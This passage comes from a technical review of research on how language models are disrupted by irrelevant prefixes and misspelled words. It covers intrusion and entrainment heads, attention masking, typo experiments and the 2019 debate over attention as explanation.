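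| Model | Loss recovered, sentence | Loss recovered, paragraph | Helpful benefit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 54% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 60% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 53% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no loss | −6% | 33% |

The study's main recovery range, 41 to 90%, applies only to the first four models. In Qwen, the short sentence caused no loss, so there was nothing to recover. With a paragraph instead, restoring the writes had no clear effect.

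Most of the prefix's influence on these heads is indirect, so an attention map of the middle layers would not show it. Before those layers, the prefix may already have changed the last token's queries and the content that heads read from the question. Blocking direct attention to the prefix doesn't undo those changes, but restoring the heads' outputs from the clean run removes their effect on those outputs.

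But high recovery doesn't show that the damage arises in the middle layers. The researchers also restored the combined output of attention and feed-forward networks in each third of the layers. In the four models other than Qwen, restoring the early third recovered −3 to 12% of the loss, the middle third 56 to 74% and the last third 69 to 115%. A later replacement brings in more of the clean computation, so it should recover more regardless of where the damage began. The method also needs a run without the prefix, and it removes much of the benefit of helpful text.

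### Intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues then searched for a small set of heads that they could treat more selectively. For each head, they multiplied its attention to the unrelated prefix by the drop in its direct support for the right answer:

$$s = \text{average of}\;\; a \times \max(0,\; c_{\text{alone}} - c_{\text{prefixed}})$$

Here *a* is the attention mass from the last token to the prefix, and *c* is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured with the question alone and again with the prefix added. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the prefix and its contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.2. It scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it put only 0.05 of its attention on the prefix, the same fall would give a score of 0.03. A head that attends to the prefix scores zero if its contribution doesn't change.

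The highest-scoring heads are the intrusion heads. The score combines two things that occur together but doesn't show that one causes the other, so the researchers also tested the heads by replacing the writes of the top 20 with clean ones. In the four models other than Qwen, this recovered 18 to 93% of the loss after a sentence and roughly 22 to 32% after a paragraph. Replacing the writes of 20 other heads from the same layers recovered 7 to 16% after a sentence and 5 to 7% after a paragraph.

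Most intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, including 17 of the top 20 in Llama and 19 in Qwen. A few of them also retrieve answers from helpful text, so Kukreja and colleagues built a separate set for further tests. They excluded the 40 heads that did most to retrieve answers, then took the 20 best-scoring heads that remained.

### What intrusion heads write

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so it splits exactly into a part from the prefix, *P*, and a part from all other tokens, *U*. The table shows how a short unrelated sentence changed each part of the combined output of the 20 selected heads. Positive numbers mean more direct support for a word. The scale differs between models, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

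| Model | Right answer, from prefix | Right answer, from other tokens | Prefix word, from prefix | Prefix word, from other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.32 | +2.19 | +0.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.66 | +1.51 | +0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −2.91 | +5.22 | +1.86 |

The heads' output from the sentence about computers hardly reduces support for "Berlin". It promotes words such as "computers". The drop in support for "Berlin" comes from the question and the other remaining tokens. Kukreja and colleagues write that most of the added promotion of words such as "computers" comes from the sentence about computers. That is true in Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, but the sentence accounts for only about half of the added promotion in Llama and a third in Mistral.

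One reason for the weaker support could be that attention weights sum to 1, so attention to the prefix leaves less for other tokens. The selected heads gave the short sentence between 9 and 25% of their attention. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of this would otherwise have gone to the start marker, the usual attention sink. The question as a whole kept its share of attention, but the heads got less support for the answer from the last token's own representation. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, more of the loss came from the words that name the subject and the relation. "Weaker reading of the question" can therefore mean less attention to its words, or the same attention to content that now supports the answer less.

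The researchers also replaced the prefix with neutral filler of the same number of tokens. Compared with filler, the unrelated text still promoted its own words, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. Only the long paragraph still reduced that support relative to filler, and only in Qwen and GPT-2 XL. In these heads, much of the lost support seems to come from placing any text before the question.

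### Masking about ten heads

Deleting an intrusion head would also remove the support it still gives the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues instead blocked its attention to the prefix. Softmax then redistributes the freed attention *a* over the remaining tokens, which divides their weights by 1 − *a*. If nothing else changes, the difference between the new write and the old one is

$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

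The mask therefore removes what the head read from the prefix and amplifies the rest. If the head gave the prefix 20% of its attention, the rest becomes 1.25 times as strong, and at 50% it doubles. Removing *P* accounts for most of the drop in support for the prefix's words, and amplifying *U* increases the head's direct support for the answer.

With a helpful prefix, masking the 20 selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by only 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.075 to 0.189 for masking a group of answer-retrieving heads. Masking the selected heads therefore left most of the model's use of evidence intact.

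The researchers then used only factual questions to choose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They applied the same mask to four other tasks in the four models other than GPT-2 XL. GSM-DC and GSM-IC are the mathematics problems with irrelevant facts from the previous section. HotpotQA asks questions that require two Wikipedia passages, and PubMedQA asks biomedical questions about an abstract. The researchers added unhelpful passages or abstracts to both. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered.

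| Task | About 10 heads masked | Top 20 heads masked, including answer-retrieving ones | Last token's state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

On HotpotQA, for example, Llama answered 68% of the questions correctly without added passages and 18% with eight added passages. Masking heads raised accuracy with the passages to 47%. Masking more heads raised it less, which supports the decision not to mask heads that retrieve evidence.

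The recoveries behind the average vary widely. The GSM-IC figure comes from two models, with recoveries of 46% and 71%. With two added abstracts on PubMedQA, the mask changed nothing in three of the four models, although Mistral had dropped from 86% to 58%. With four abstracts, the mask raised Mistral from 58% to 79%. The study's appendix also gives a PubMedQA recovery of 45%, based only on settings in which the researchers tested all three interventions. Using that figure would lower the mean over the four tasks from 57% to 52%.

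It is also unclear how far the result confirms the account of factual questions. On those questions, the right answer's logit in Llama fell by 1.45 after a short sentence and 1.88 after a paragraph. Masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009 and 0.015, less than 1% of each loss. A small change in logits can flip an answer when two candidates are close, but the study doesn't show that this explains the much larger gains on the other tasks. The passages added in HotpotQA can also contain plausible wrong answers, unlike a stray remark about computers.

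The last column of the table comes from an oracle patch, so called because it needs information a user wouldn't have. At each generated token, the patch replaces the last token's whole running representation with the one from a run without the distractor. In Llama, Kukreja and colleagues did this before layer 30, counting from zero, so only two of the model's 32 layers remained. The patch therefore brings in an almost finished answer, and recovery near 100% is only weak evidence of where the damage arose. The researchers treat the patch as a diagnostic reference, not a practical remedy or a formal upper limit.

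The researchers also note that the mask requires access to the model's internals and paired prompts for choosing the heads. Someone must specify which tokens count as context, because the mask can't determine what is relevant. When helpful and irrelevant text appeared together, masking all of it lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers tested the mask only on English tasks and models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They didn't test it on code, multi-turn dialogue or adversarial text. Their oracle patch also worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but that doesn't show whether the mask would.

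In each model, at least nine of the ten chosen heads were the same for every task. But Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version shared only six of ten, so a mask chosen for one version may not suit the other.

### Contextual entrainment

The growing support for "computers" is an example of contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to promote any word that has already appeared in its input. Niu and colleagues named the effect and measured it in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, placing a random word before a question raised that word's logit by 4.0, and placing an unrelated statement there raised the logit of the statement's key word by 4.9. Statements related to the question also promoted their own words, but they raised the logit of the right answer too.

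Even a large relative increase in a word's probability may not produce an error. The average probability of the word from the unrelated statement rose about thirtyfold, but only from 0.008% to 0.25%. The right answer's average probability fell from 38% to 35%, so the promoted word's gain accounts for only a small part of that drop. This fits the finding that promoting a prefix word and reducing support for the right answer are partly separate effects.

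Larger models copied irrelevant words more strongly without coming closer to choosing them. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues fitted the gain of the promoted word to a power law, *aNᵇ*, where *N* is the number of parameters. The exponent *b* was −0.33 for words in false statements and +0.09 for words in unrelated ones. Between the smallest model and the largest, the gain from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, but only the largest model scored the right answer above the false one on average. The gain from an unrelated statement rose from 3.02 to 4.61, but the right answer's lead over the promoted word also grew, from 3.3 to 6.0.

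### Entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues used gradient descent to choose which of Llama-3.1-8B's heads to turn off. The training objective rewarded a larger gap between the right answer and the distracting word, with a penalty for each head turned off. Turning a head off sets its entire output to zero, unlike the mask on intrusion heads. They ran the search separately for each relation, such as country and capital or company and headquarters.

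For capitals, it selected 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. The table shows how switching them off affected the model's answers to test questions that followed a distracting statement.

| Measure | Question alone | With distractor | With distractor, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.5 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.8 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Average rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

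The heads clearly help promote the distracting word. But the right answer ranked first in all three conditions, so switching the heads off corrected no errors on this test set. It also left the distracting word with a lower logit than it had for the question alone, which means it did more than undo the distractor's effect. It had little effect on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation, with drops of up to about 3 percentage points on the main measure.

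Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each relation, between 3 and 11% of the total, and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the task. But some of the differences between relations could come from the search itself, which weakens that conclusion. When they ran the search five more times for the capitals relation, it selected 60 to 96 heads each time, and any two runs shared only 32 to 55% of the heads that either had selected.

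In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this by applying a similar search to 19 relations. Their distractors were true parallel facts, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." before a question about China's capital. They counted only cases in which the model preferred the right answer without the distractor and the distractor reduced that answer's lead by at least 0.5.

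A search over all the relations together found 80 heads. Turning them off restored 1.46 times the lost lead, compared with 1.40 for sets of 80 heads found separately for each relation. Values above 1 again mean that the intervention more than undid the distractor's effect. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one relation's own set. Turning off heads that the separate searches found often was almost as effective as turning off the shared set, while turning off rarely found ones restored only 0.08 of the loss. Each relation-specific set still worked best on its own relation, so Zheng and Shi conclude that entrainment depends on a shared core plus parts that vary with the relation. Turning off the shared set also did less harm to performance on questions without distractors than turning off the relation-specific sets did.

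Liu and Chu reached a similar conclusion for whole sentences. In six models, they searched separately for attention heads to turn off for each of 16 relations, then kept the heads found in at least half the searches. With all heads on, including a sentence in the prompt raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 2.02. Turning off the shared heads, 2 to 4% of the total, reduced this increase to 1.11, while turning off the heads found for each relation reduced it to 0.05. Turning off random sets of heads the same size as the shared set had almost no effect.

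Turning off the shared heads also raised average accuracy on questions with a distracting sentence from 60.7% to 64.5%, but lowered it by 2.3 percentage points on questions without one. One model, the base version of Gemma-2-9B, did much worse than average, losing 8.7 points on questions without a distracting sentence and still answering only 9.3% correctly with one.

### Why the two searches find different heads

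In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. This is weak evidence by itself, because 20 heads drawn at random would miss all 36 about half the time. The top 150 intrusion heads are more informative. They include seven of the 36, close to the 5.3 expected by chance, so the two rankings appear unrelated. The heads are also at different depths, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads but only three of the 36 entrainment heads in the last third of the layers.

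The two methods are likely to find different heads. The intrusion score counts only a head's direct contribution to the answer's logit, not its effects through later layers, so it favours heads near the output. The entrainment search turns a head off and measures the final result, so it can also find earlier heads that pass information about a word to later ones. It also rewards suppressing the distracting word, which the intrusion score does not measure.

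The two studies also used different prompts to search for heads. Niu and colleagues used statements about another country's capital, which tend to help the model answer correctly, while Kukreja and colleagues used text from unrelated domains. Kukreja and colleagues compared their intrusion heads only with the published set for one relation in one model, so the larger shared sets might overlap more with them.

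## Misspelled words in the prompt

Most of the experiments so far added correctly spelled text to an intact question, but a typing error damages the question itself. *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of typing error with harmless additions to the prompt. A neighbouring-key error replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, so "explains" becomes "expkains". A swap exchanges two adjacent letters, so "melted" becomes "meltde". The additions were fillers such as "um" or "you know", which leave every original word intact.

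The researchers tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA tests practical common sense with two options per question, HellaSwag asks for the most likely of four continuations, and GSM8K contains school math problems. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 0.845 with clean prompts.

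| Share of words affected | Neighbouring-key errors | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.760 | 0.692 | 0.836 |
| 10% | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.840 |
| 20% | 0.461 | 0.338 | 0.842 |
| 30% | 0.191 | 0.163 | 0.840 |

The other models showed the same contrast. With 10% of words affected, swaps lowered each model's accuracy on GSM8K by 20 to 28 percentage points, while fillers changed accuracy by at most 2 points on any benchmark. Typing errors lowered accuracy least on BoolQ, by 5 to 12 points. With errors in 30% of words, all four models scored close to chance on PIQA.

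Fillers can do slight harm in larger amounts. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) inserted enough of them to lengthen questions by almost half, which lowered the average accuracy of five open models by 2.6 points. That is a small loss for so much added text, and it agrees with the results for neutral filler in long inputs.

### Damaged numbers

Part of the accuracy loss on GSM8K comes from swaps that change numbers rather than misspell words. A swap can turn 36 into 63, which changes the right answer, so a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean problem. The model failed in 77% of the cases where a swap damaged a number, compared with 33% of the others.

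Other researchers leave numbers intact for this reason, and they find smaller losses. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, neighbouring-key errors lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.2 points and swaps by only 1.9. Accuracy barely changed until errors affected about 12% of the words. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, however, swaps were the more harmful error for every model on GSM8K, though not consistently on the other benchmarks. Damaged numbers may explain the difference, but they can't explain the large losses on PIQA.

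Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, also kept typos out of numbers. They tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages and found that performance fell steadily as errors increased. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used the same error generator on GPT-5.2. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.8% to 95.5%, 94.3% and 91.0% at error rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. People who compared a sample of the damaged prompts with the originals judged that 88% kept their meaning and key information at the lowest error rate, and 63% at the highest. Some questions may therefore be unanswerable for any reader at high error rates.

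### GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to misspellings with its reasoning switched on than with it off, even though reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to work out what a misspelled word should be. With neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words, its average over the four benchmarks fell from 0.908 to 0.815 without reasoning and from 0.905 to 0.758 with it. Swaps lowered accuracy by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 with it.

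This test used only 100 questions per benchmark. The gap between the two modes under neighbouring-key errors is 23 answers out of 400, so it could easily be smaller or larger in a repeat. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B. On 164 GSM8K problems with numbers protected, reasoning reduced the loss caused by neighbouring-key errors from 6.8 points to 1.8. In tasks using software tools, however, *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models were mostly less robust to noise than other models, and sometimes invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible. Reasoning therefore seems to help with some kinds of damage and not others.

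### From a typing error to attention diversion

A typing error affects a language model partly because it can change how the tokenizer divides the text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of adjacent pieces. A common word therefore becomes one token, but its misspelled form may not be in the vocabulary and may be split into several. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg".

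Models can often put the pieces of a divided word back together. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the last piece attends unusually strongly to the earlier pieces in the first two layers, and the model recovers the whole word mainly in the early to middle layers. But for 23% of the divided words, the researchers could never read the whole word from the last piece's representation.

Zhu and colleagues propose that rare fragments also draw attention mass away from useful text, an effect they call attention diversion. They measure it as the share of attention mass on damaged tokens. With 10% of words affected, this share ranged from 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.24 in Qwen3.5-9B for neighbouring-key errors, and from 0.10 to 0.31 for swaps. It stayed below 0.025 for fillers. In Llama, the share was highest in the middle and final layers.

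These shares overstate how much attention the errors divert, because the same words would receive some attention if they were spelled correctly. A better comparison comes from a check that the researchers ran for a later experiment, in which the affected words received 7.9% of the attention in the clean prompt and 12.1% in the damaged one. The errors therefore moved about 4% of the total. The paper illustrates its account with a very atypical problem, in which fragments took 67% of Llama's attention in four layers and the answer changed from 14 to 4.

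The amount of attention the fragments draw also doesn't predict which tasks lose the most accuracy. In Llama, the fragments drew less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but accuracy fell much more on GSM8K.

### The length-matched control

Typing errors can break words into more tokens, which makes a prompt slightly longer, so Zhu and colleagues compared them with harmless text of about the same length. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems with 10% of words affected. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the length of the clean prompt.

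| Prompt | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 0.694 |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 0.686 |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 0.662 |
| Neighbouring-key errors | 62 | 0.080 | 0.642 |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 0.682 |

The researchers conclude that fragmentation does the harm, not length. The filler results support the claim about length, since fillers added the most tokens but lowered the score by less than one point. The evidence that fragmentation does harm is weak. Neighbouring-key errors scored only 2 points below padding, a difference of 10 problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Swaps caused just as much fragmentation but scored higher than padding.

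The row for swaps shows a drop in accuracy of about one point. This is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the same error at the same rate lowered the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.698 to 0.420.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps don't fit and rely instead on a regression over 4,160 cases from all models, benchmarks and error rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds that a correct answer became wrong, while the same increase in attention diversion raised them by about a quarter. But prompts with more errors have more damaged numbers and unreadable words as well as more fragments, so the regression can't isolate the effect of fragmentation.

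Researchers can isolate the effect of fragmentation by splitting correctly spelled words in unusual places. When Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this to whole prompts in *Broken Tokens?*, Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.7 points on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.1. In the main experiment, Llama lost 18 to 28 points when only a tenth of the words contained errors, so fragmentation alone seems too weak to explain those losses. Zhu and colleagues found further evidence of this in Llama-3.3-70B. Errors typical of scanned text fragmented words more than swaps did, yet accuracy on 100 problems fell from 0.95 to only 0.91 with scanning errors, compared with 0.79 with swaps. They suggest that the model had seen the fragments from scanning errors before.

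### Restoring attention and content separately

Zhu and colleagues then ran a factorial experiment to test whether the harm comes from misplaced attention or from damaged content. They ran each model on a clean problem from GSM8K and on a version with swaps in 10% of its words. From the clean run, they copied the attention scores of every head, the starting vectors of the tokens, or both into the second run.

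The two versions differ in length, so the researchers had to match each fragment with its original token. If a word has broken into *K* fragments and each inherits the full score, the word gets up to *K* times its proper weight. They therefore subtracted log *K* from each fragment's score *s*, because

$$e^{s-\log K} = \frac{e^{s}}{K}$$

The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each change recovered, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Negative values mean that the change reduced accuracy below that of the damaged prompt.

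| Model | Points lost | Clean attention, damaged words | Clean words, damaged attention | Both clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% (−88 to −8) | +56% (24 to 88) | +71% (41 to 103) |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% (−87 to 10) | +25% (−8 to 56) | +54% (17 to 94) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% (−164 to −3) | −27% (−100 to 15) | +45% (9 to 79) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% (−625 to −64) | +21% (−100 to 83) | −50% (−300 to 18) |

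Each cell is based on 100 problems. The swaps reduced Llama's correct answers by 34. Compared with that reduced score, clean attention alone lowered the number correct by another 14, clean words alone raised it by 19, and both together raised it by 24. The intervals are wide because the samples are small. They are widest for Qwen because the denominator is the number of correct answers lost to the swaps, which was only 14 for Qwen.

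Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content are coupled, so repairing only one does not work. Restoring both recovered more than the sum of the separate effects in every model, with 71% against 15% in Llama. However, much of that difference arises because restoring clean attention alone did harm, which lowers the sum. Adding clean attention to clean words gained 5 answers in Llama, 7 in Mistral and 16 in Gemma, and lost 10 in Qwen. Only the Gemma result gives much reason to think that attention needs its own repair.

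It is also unclear how damaged the attention was in the condition with clean words, because the protocol describes replacing the starting vectors but does not mention holding the attention scores fixed. If the model recomputed its attention from the clean words, this condition also repaired some of the attention.

### Why correctly aimed attention can do harm

Applying attention weights from the clean prompt to the misspelled prompt lowered accuracy in all four models, and the confidence interval excludes zero in three of them. One possible reason is that attention weights determine only where a head reads. If swapping two digits has turned 36 into 63, the clean weights direct the head to the correct position, but it still reads 63. When the model computes its own attention, it may rely less on a word that makes no sense and more on the words around it.

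A second possible reason is that a misspelled word needs different attention. Its last fragment has to attend to the earlier ones, but the clean run contains no pattern for this because the word wasn't split there. Tsuji and colleagues found that the heads whose attention changed most with typing errors spread it more widely over the context, which may help the model identify the intended word. But those heads were not clearly essential, since switching them off did more harm than switching off random heads in Gemma 2 2B, but less in the 9B and 27B versions.

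Some of the harm may come from the procedure. Restoring both attention and content should bring a model close to its clean accuracy, yet Qwen did worse than with the damaged prompt. The researchers confirmed that their code changes nothing when a prompt has no errors, but this does not test what happens when they impose one run's attention on a run of different length. Qwen3.5-9B is also a hybrid that uses softmax attention in only some of its layers, so they could not copy attention scores into the rest.

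In a separate experiment on Llama, Zhu and colleagues reduced attention to unusual tokens, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. They infer that the model needs the fragments to reconstruct the intended words. That is plausible, since a fragment such as "expkains" still contains most of "explains", but the intervention was crude. It multiplied each attention weight by

$$\sigma(-\lambda s_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

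where *s*ⱼ is the distance between token *j*'s representation and the average one, and *λ* was 0.5 or 0.9. This factor is never more than one half, even for a perfectly ordinary token. Unless the weights are rescaled afterwards, the intervention weakens everything the heads read. It also selects tokens for being unusual, not for being misspelled, so it can suppress intact numbers or the start marker. The 31-point drop is therefore poor evidence about fragments in particular. Other attempts to redirect attention by hand have used more selective methods.

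### Needed words and the shape of the decline

The clearest result is that the harm from misspellings depends mostly on whether the model needs the misspelled words. Zhu and colleagues took math problems from GSM-IC, each containing an irrelevant sentence, and swapped letters either in the content needed for the answer or in an irrelevant passage of the same length. Errors in the needed content lowered the score by 21.0 points, while errors in the irrelevant passage lowered it by 2.5, which is not reliably different from zero. The model attended to the fragments of the misspelled words in both cases, so diverting attention does little harm to the answer by itself.

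This also helps explain how accuracy declines as errors accumulate. Suppose that a problem contains four essential words or numbers, and that the model fails if any of them is damaged. If errors affect a share *r* of all words at random, all four remain intact with probability (1 − *r*)⁴. Multiplying this by Qwen's clean accuracy of 0.845 gives predicted accuracies of 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20 at the four error rates. The measured values for swaps were 0.69, 0.57, 0.34 and 0.16. Neighbouring-key errors fit less well, because they reduce accuracy slowly at first and then faster.

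With swaps, accuracy at first falls roughly in proportion to the number of damaged words. It doesn't collapse suddenly, but the fall is too steep to fully count as graceful degradation. Fillers barely reduce accuracy at any of the four rates, because they leave all the needed words in place.

The number of errors per word also matters. Hu and colleagues found that making three changes in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one change in each of 50%. A word with one error is often still readable in context, but a word with three may not be. Across all their alterations, including simulated speech, accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with the number of the question's original tokens that survived and only weakly with the number of new tokens.

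### Failed repairs

If damaged words cause the loss, correcting them before the model answers should help. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a spelling checker, a prompt that accounted for noise, and self-repair, in which the model itself rewrote the question. They also had the much larger Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the question. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each method recovered.

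| Method | BoolQ, neighbouring key | BoolQ, swap | GSM8K, neighbouring key | GSM8K, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | +30% | −10% | +13% | −29% |
| Noise-aware prompt | −150% | −80% | −25% | −50% |
| Self-repair | −600% | −620% | +50% | 0% |
| Rewriting by the 70B model | +114% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The errors had lowered accuracy on BoolQ by only 10 points, so the 30% of the loss that the spelling checker recovered amounts to three questions out of 100. Letter swaps often led the checker to choose a real but wrong word. Self-repair reduced BoolQ accuracy from 0.73 to 0.13 because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Guessing yes or no would have scored about 0.5, so many of the responses probably contained no usable answer.

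Step-by-step prompting had more mixed results than the paper's summary suggests. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K with swaps from 0.40 to 0.70, but it raised accuracy on clean problems even more, from 0.42 to 0.90. The gap between clean and damaged prompts therefore grew from 2 to 20 percentage points. Working through a problem in steps makes a model better at mathematics but does not reveal the original value of a damaged number.

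Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to coupling, arguing that each method repairs only attention or only content. This explanation doesn't fit spelling correction. Replacing a misspelled word with the correct one repairs both, because the model computes its attention from the corrected text. When the researchers restored the original tokens, all four models necessarily returned to their clean accuracy, because their input was the clean prompt again.

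A simpler explanation is that the corrections were too often wrong. An automatic detector working only from the damaged text found misspelled words fairly well, but the correction step restored the original word only 67 to 70% of the time, and 22 to 25% of its repairs were false. Correction did not reliably improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and benchmark. A wrong but fluent word can be worse than a fragment because it doesn't look unusual. Numbers are even harder to correct, because 63 is as valid as 36 and the damaged prompt may contain no clue to which one the writer meant.

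## The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

The misspelling experiments imposed attention weights from one prompt on another and recorded the effect on the answers. Similar experiments were central to a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they generally don't. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the evidence was too weak for that conclusion.

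Both papers tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer makes the prediction from it. Each text has only one set of attention weights, so a heat map is much easier to draw than for a transformer with hundreds of heads. But the LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state before the attention layer weighs them.

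### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They used two such measures. The gradient is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is how much the prediction changes when the word is removed.

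They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure, with a separate number for each class in two-class tasks. The averaging model replaces the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains nothing from neighbouring words.

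| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
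| Hospital records, type of anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On the newsgroup posts, the LSTM's attention agreed with the gradient on only about 55% of pairs, while the averaging model's agreed on about 83%.

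Some of the disagreement could be noise. An IMDB review has about 180 words, most of them irrelevant to its sentiment, and a method's ranking of the irrelevant words is mostly arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other, by more than 0.2 on average, even though the same noise affects them. Noise also can't easily explain why attention did so much better in the averaging model.

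The more likely cause is the LSTM. Attention assigns weights to the LSTM's hidden states, but a heat map shows those weights over words. In the phrase "waste of time", the hidden state for "time" may contain much of the information from "waste", so a large weight on "time" doesn't mean that the word "time" mattered.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The second test was whether different attention would have changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and replaced only the weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words at random, 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the output almost unchanged:

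$$\text{maximize } \mathrm{JSD}(a', a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p(a') - p(a)| \le 0.01$$

Here *a* is the original set of weights, *a*′ is the new one and *p* is the predicted probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and at most 0.69, when no word has weight in both. For question answering, which has more possible outputs, the limit on the change was 0.05.

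In one example, a reviewer calls a film a waste of time, and the LSTM gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original attention falls mainly on "waste". The search found weights that fall mainly on "was" and also give 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one to explain it is misleading.

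Across the tasks, the search often found weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. Shuffling the weights also left many predictions almost unchanged, even when a single word had most of the attention. The clearest exception was hospital records that the LSTM classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction substantially. This is probably because a few words are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes and the prediction depends on attending to them.

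### Three objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and objected only to the second test. Their first objection is that attention weights can't vary independently of the model. The network learns its attention layer together with the rest of its parameters, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce such weights.

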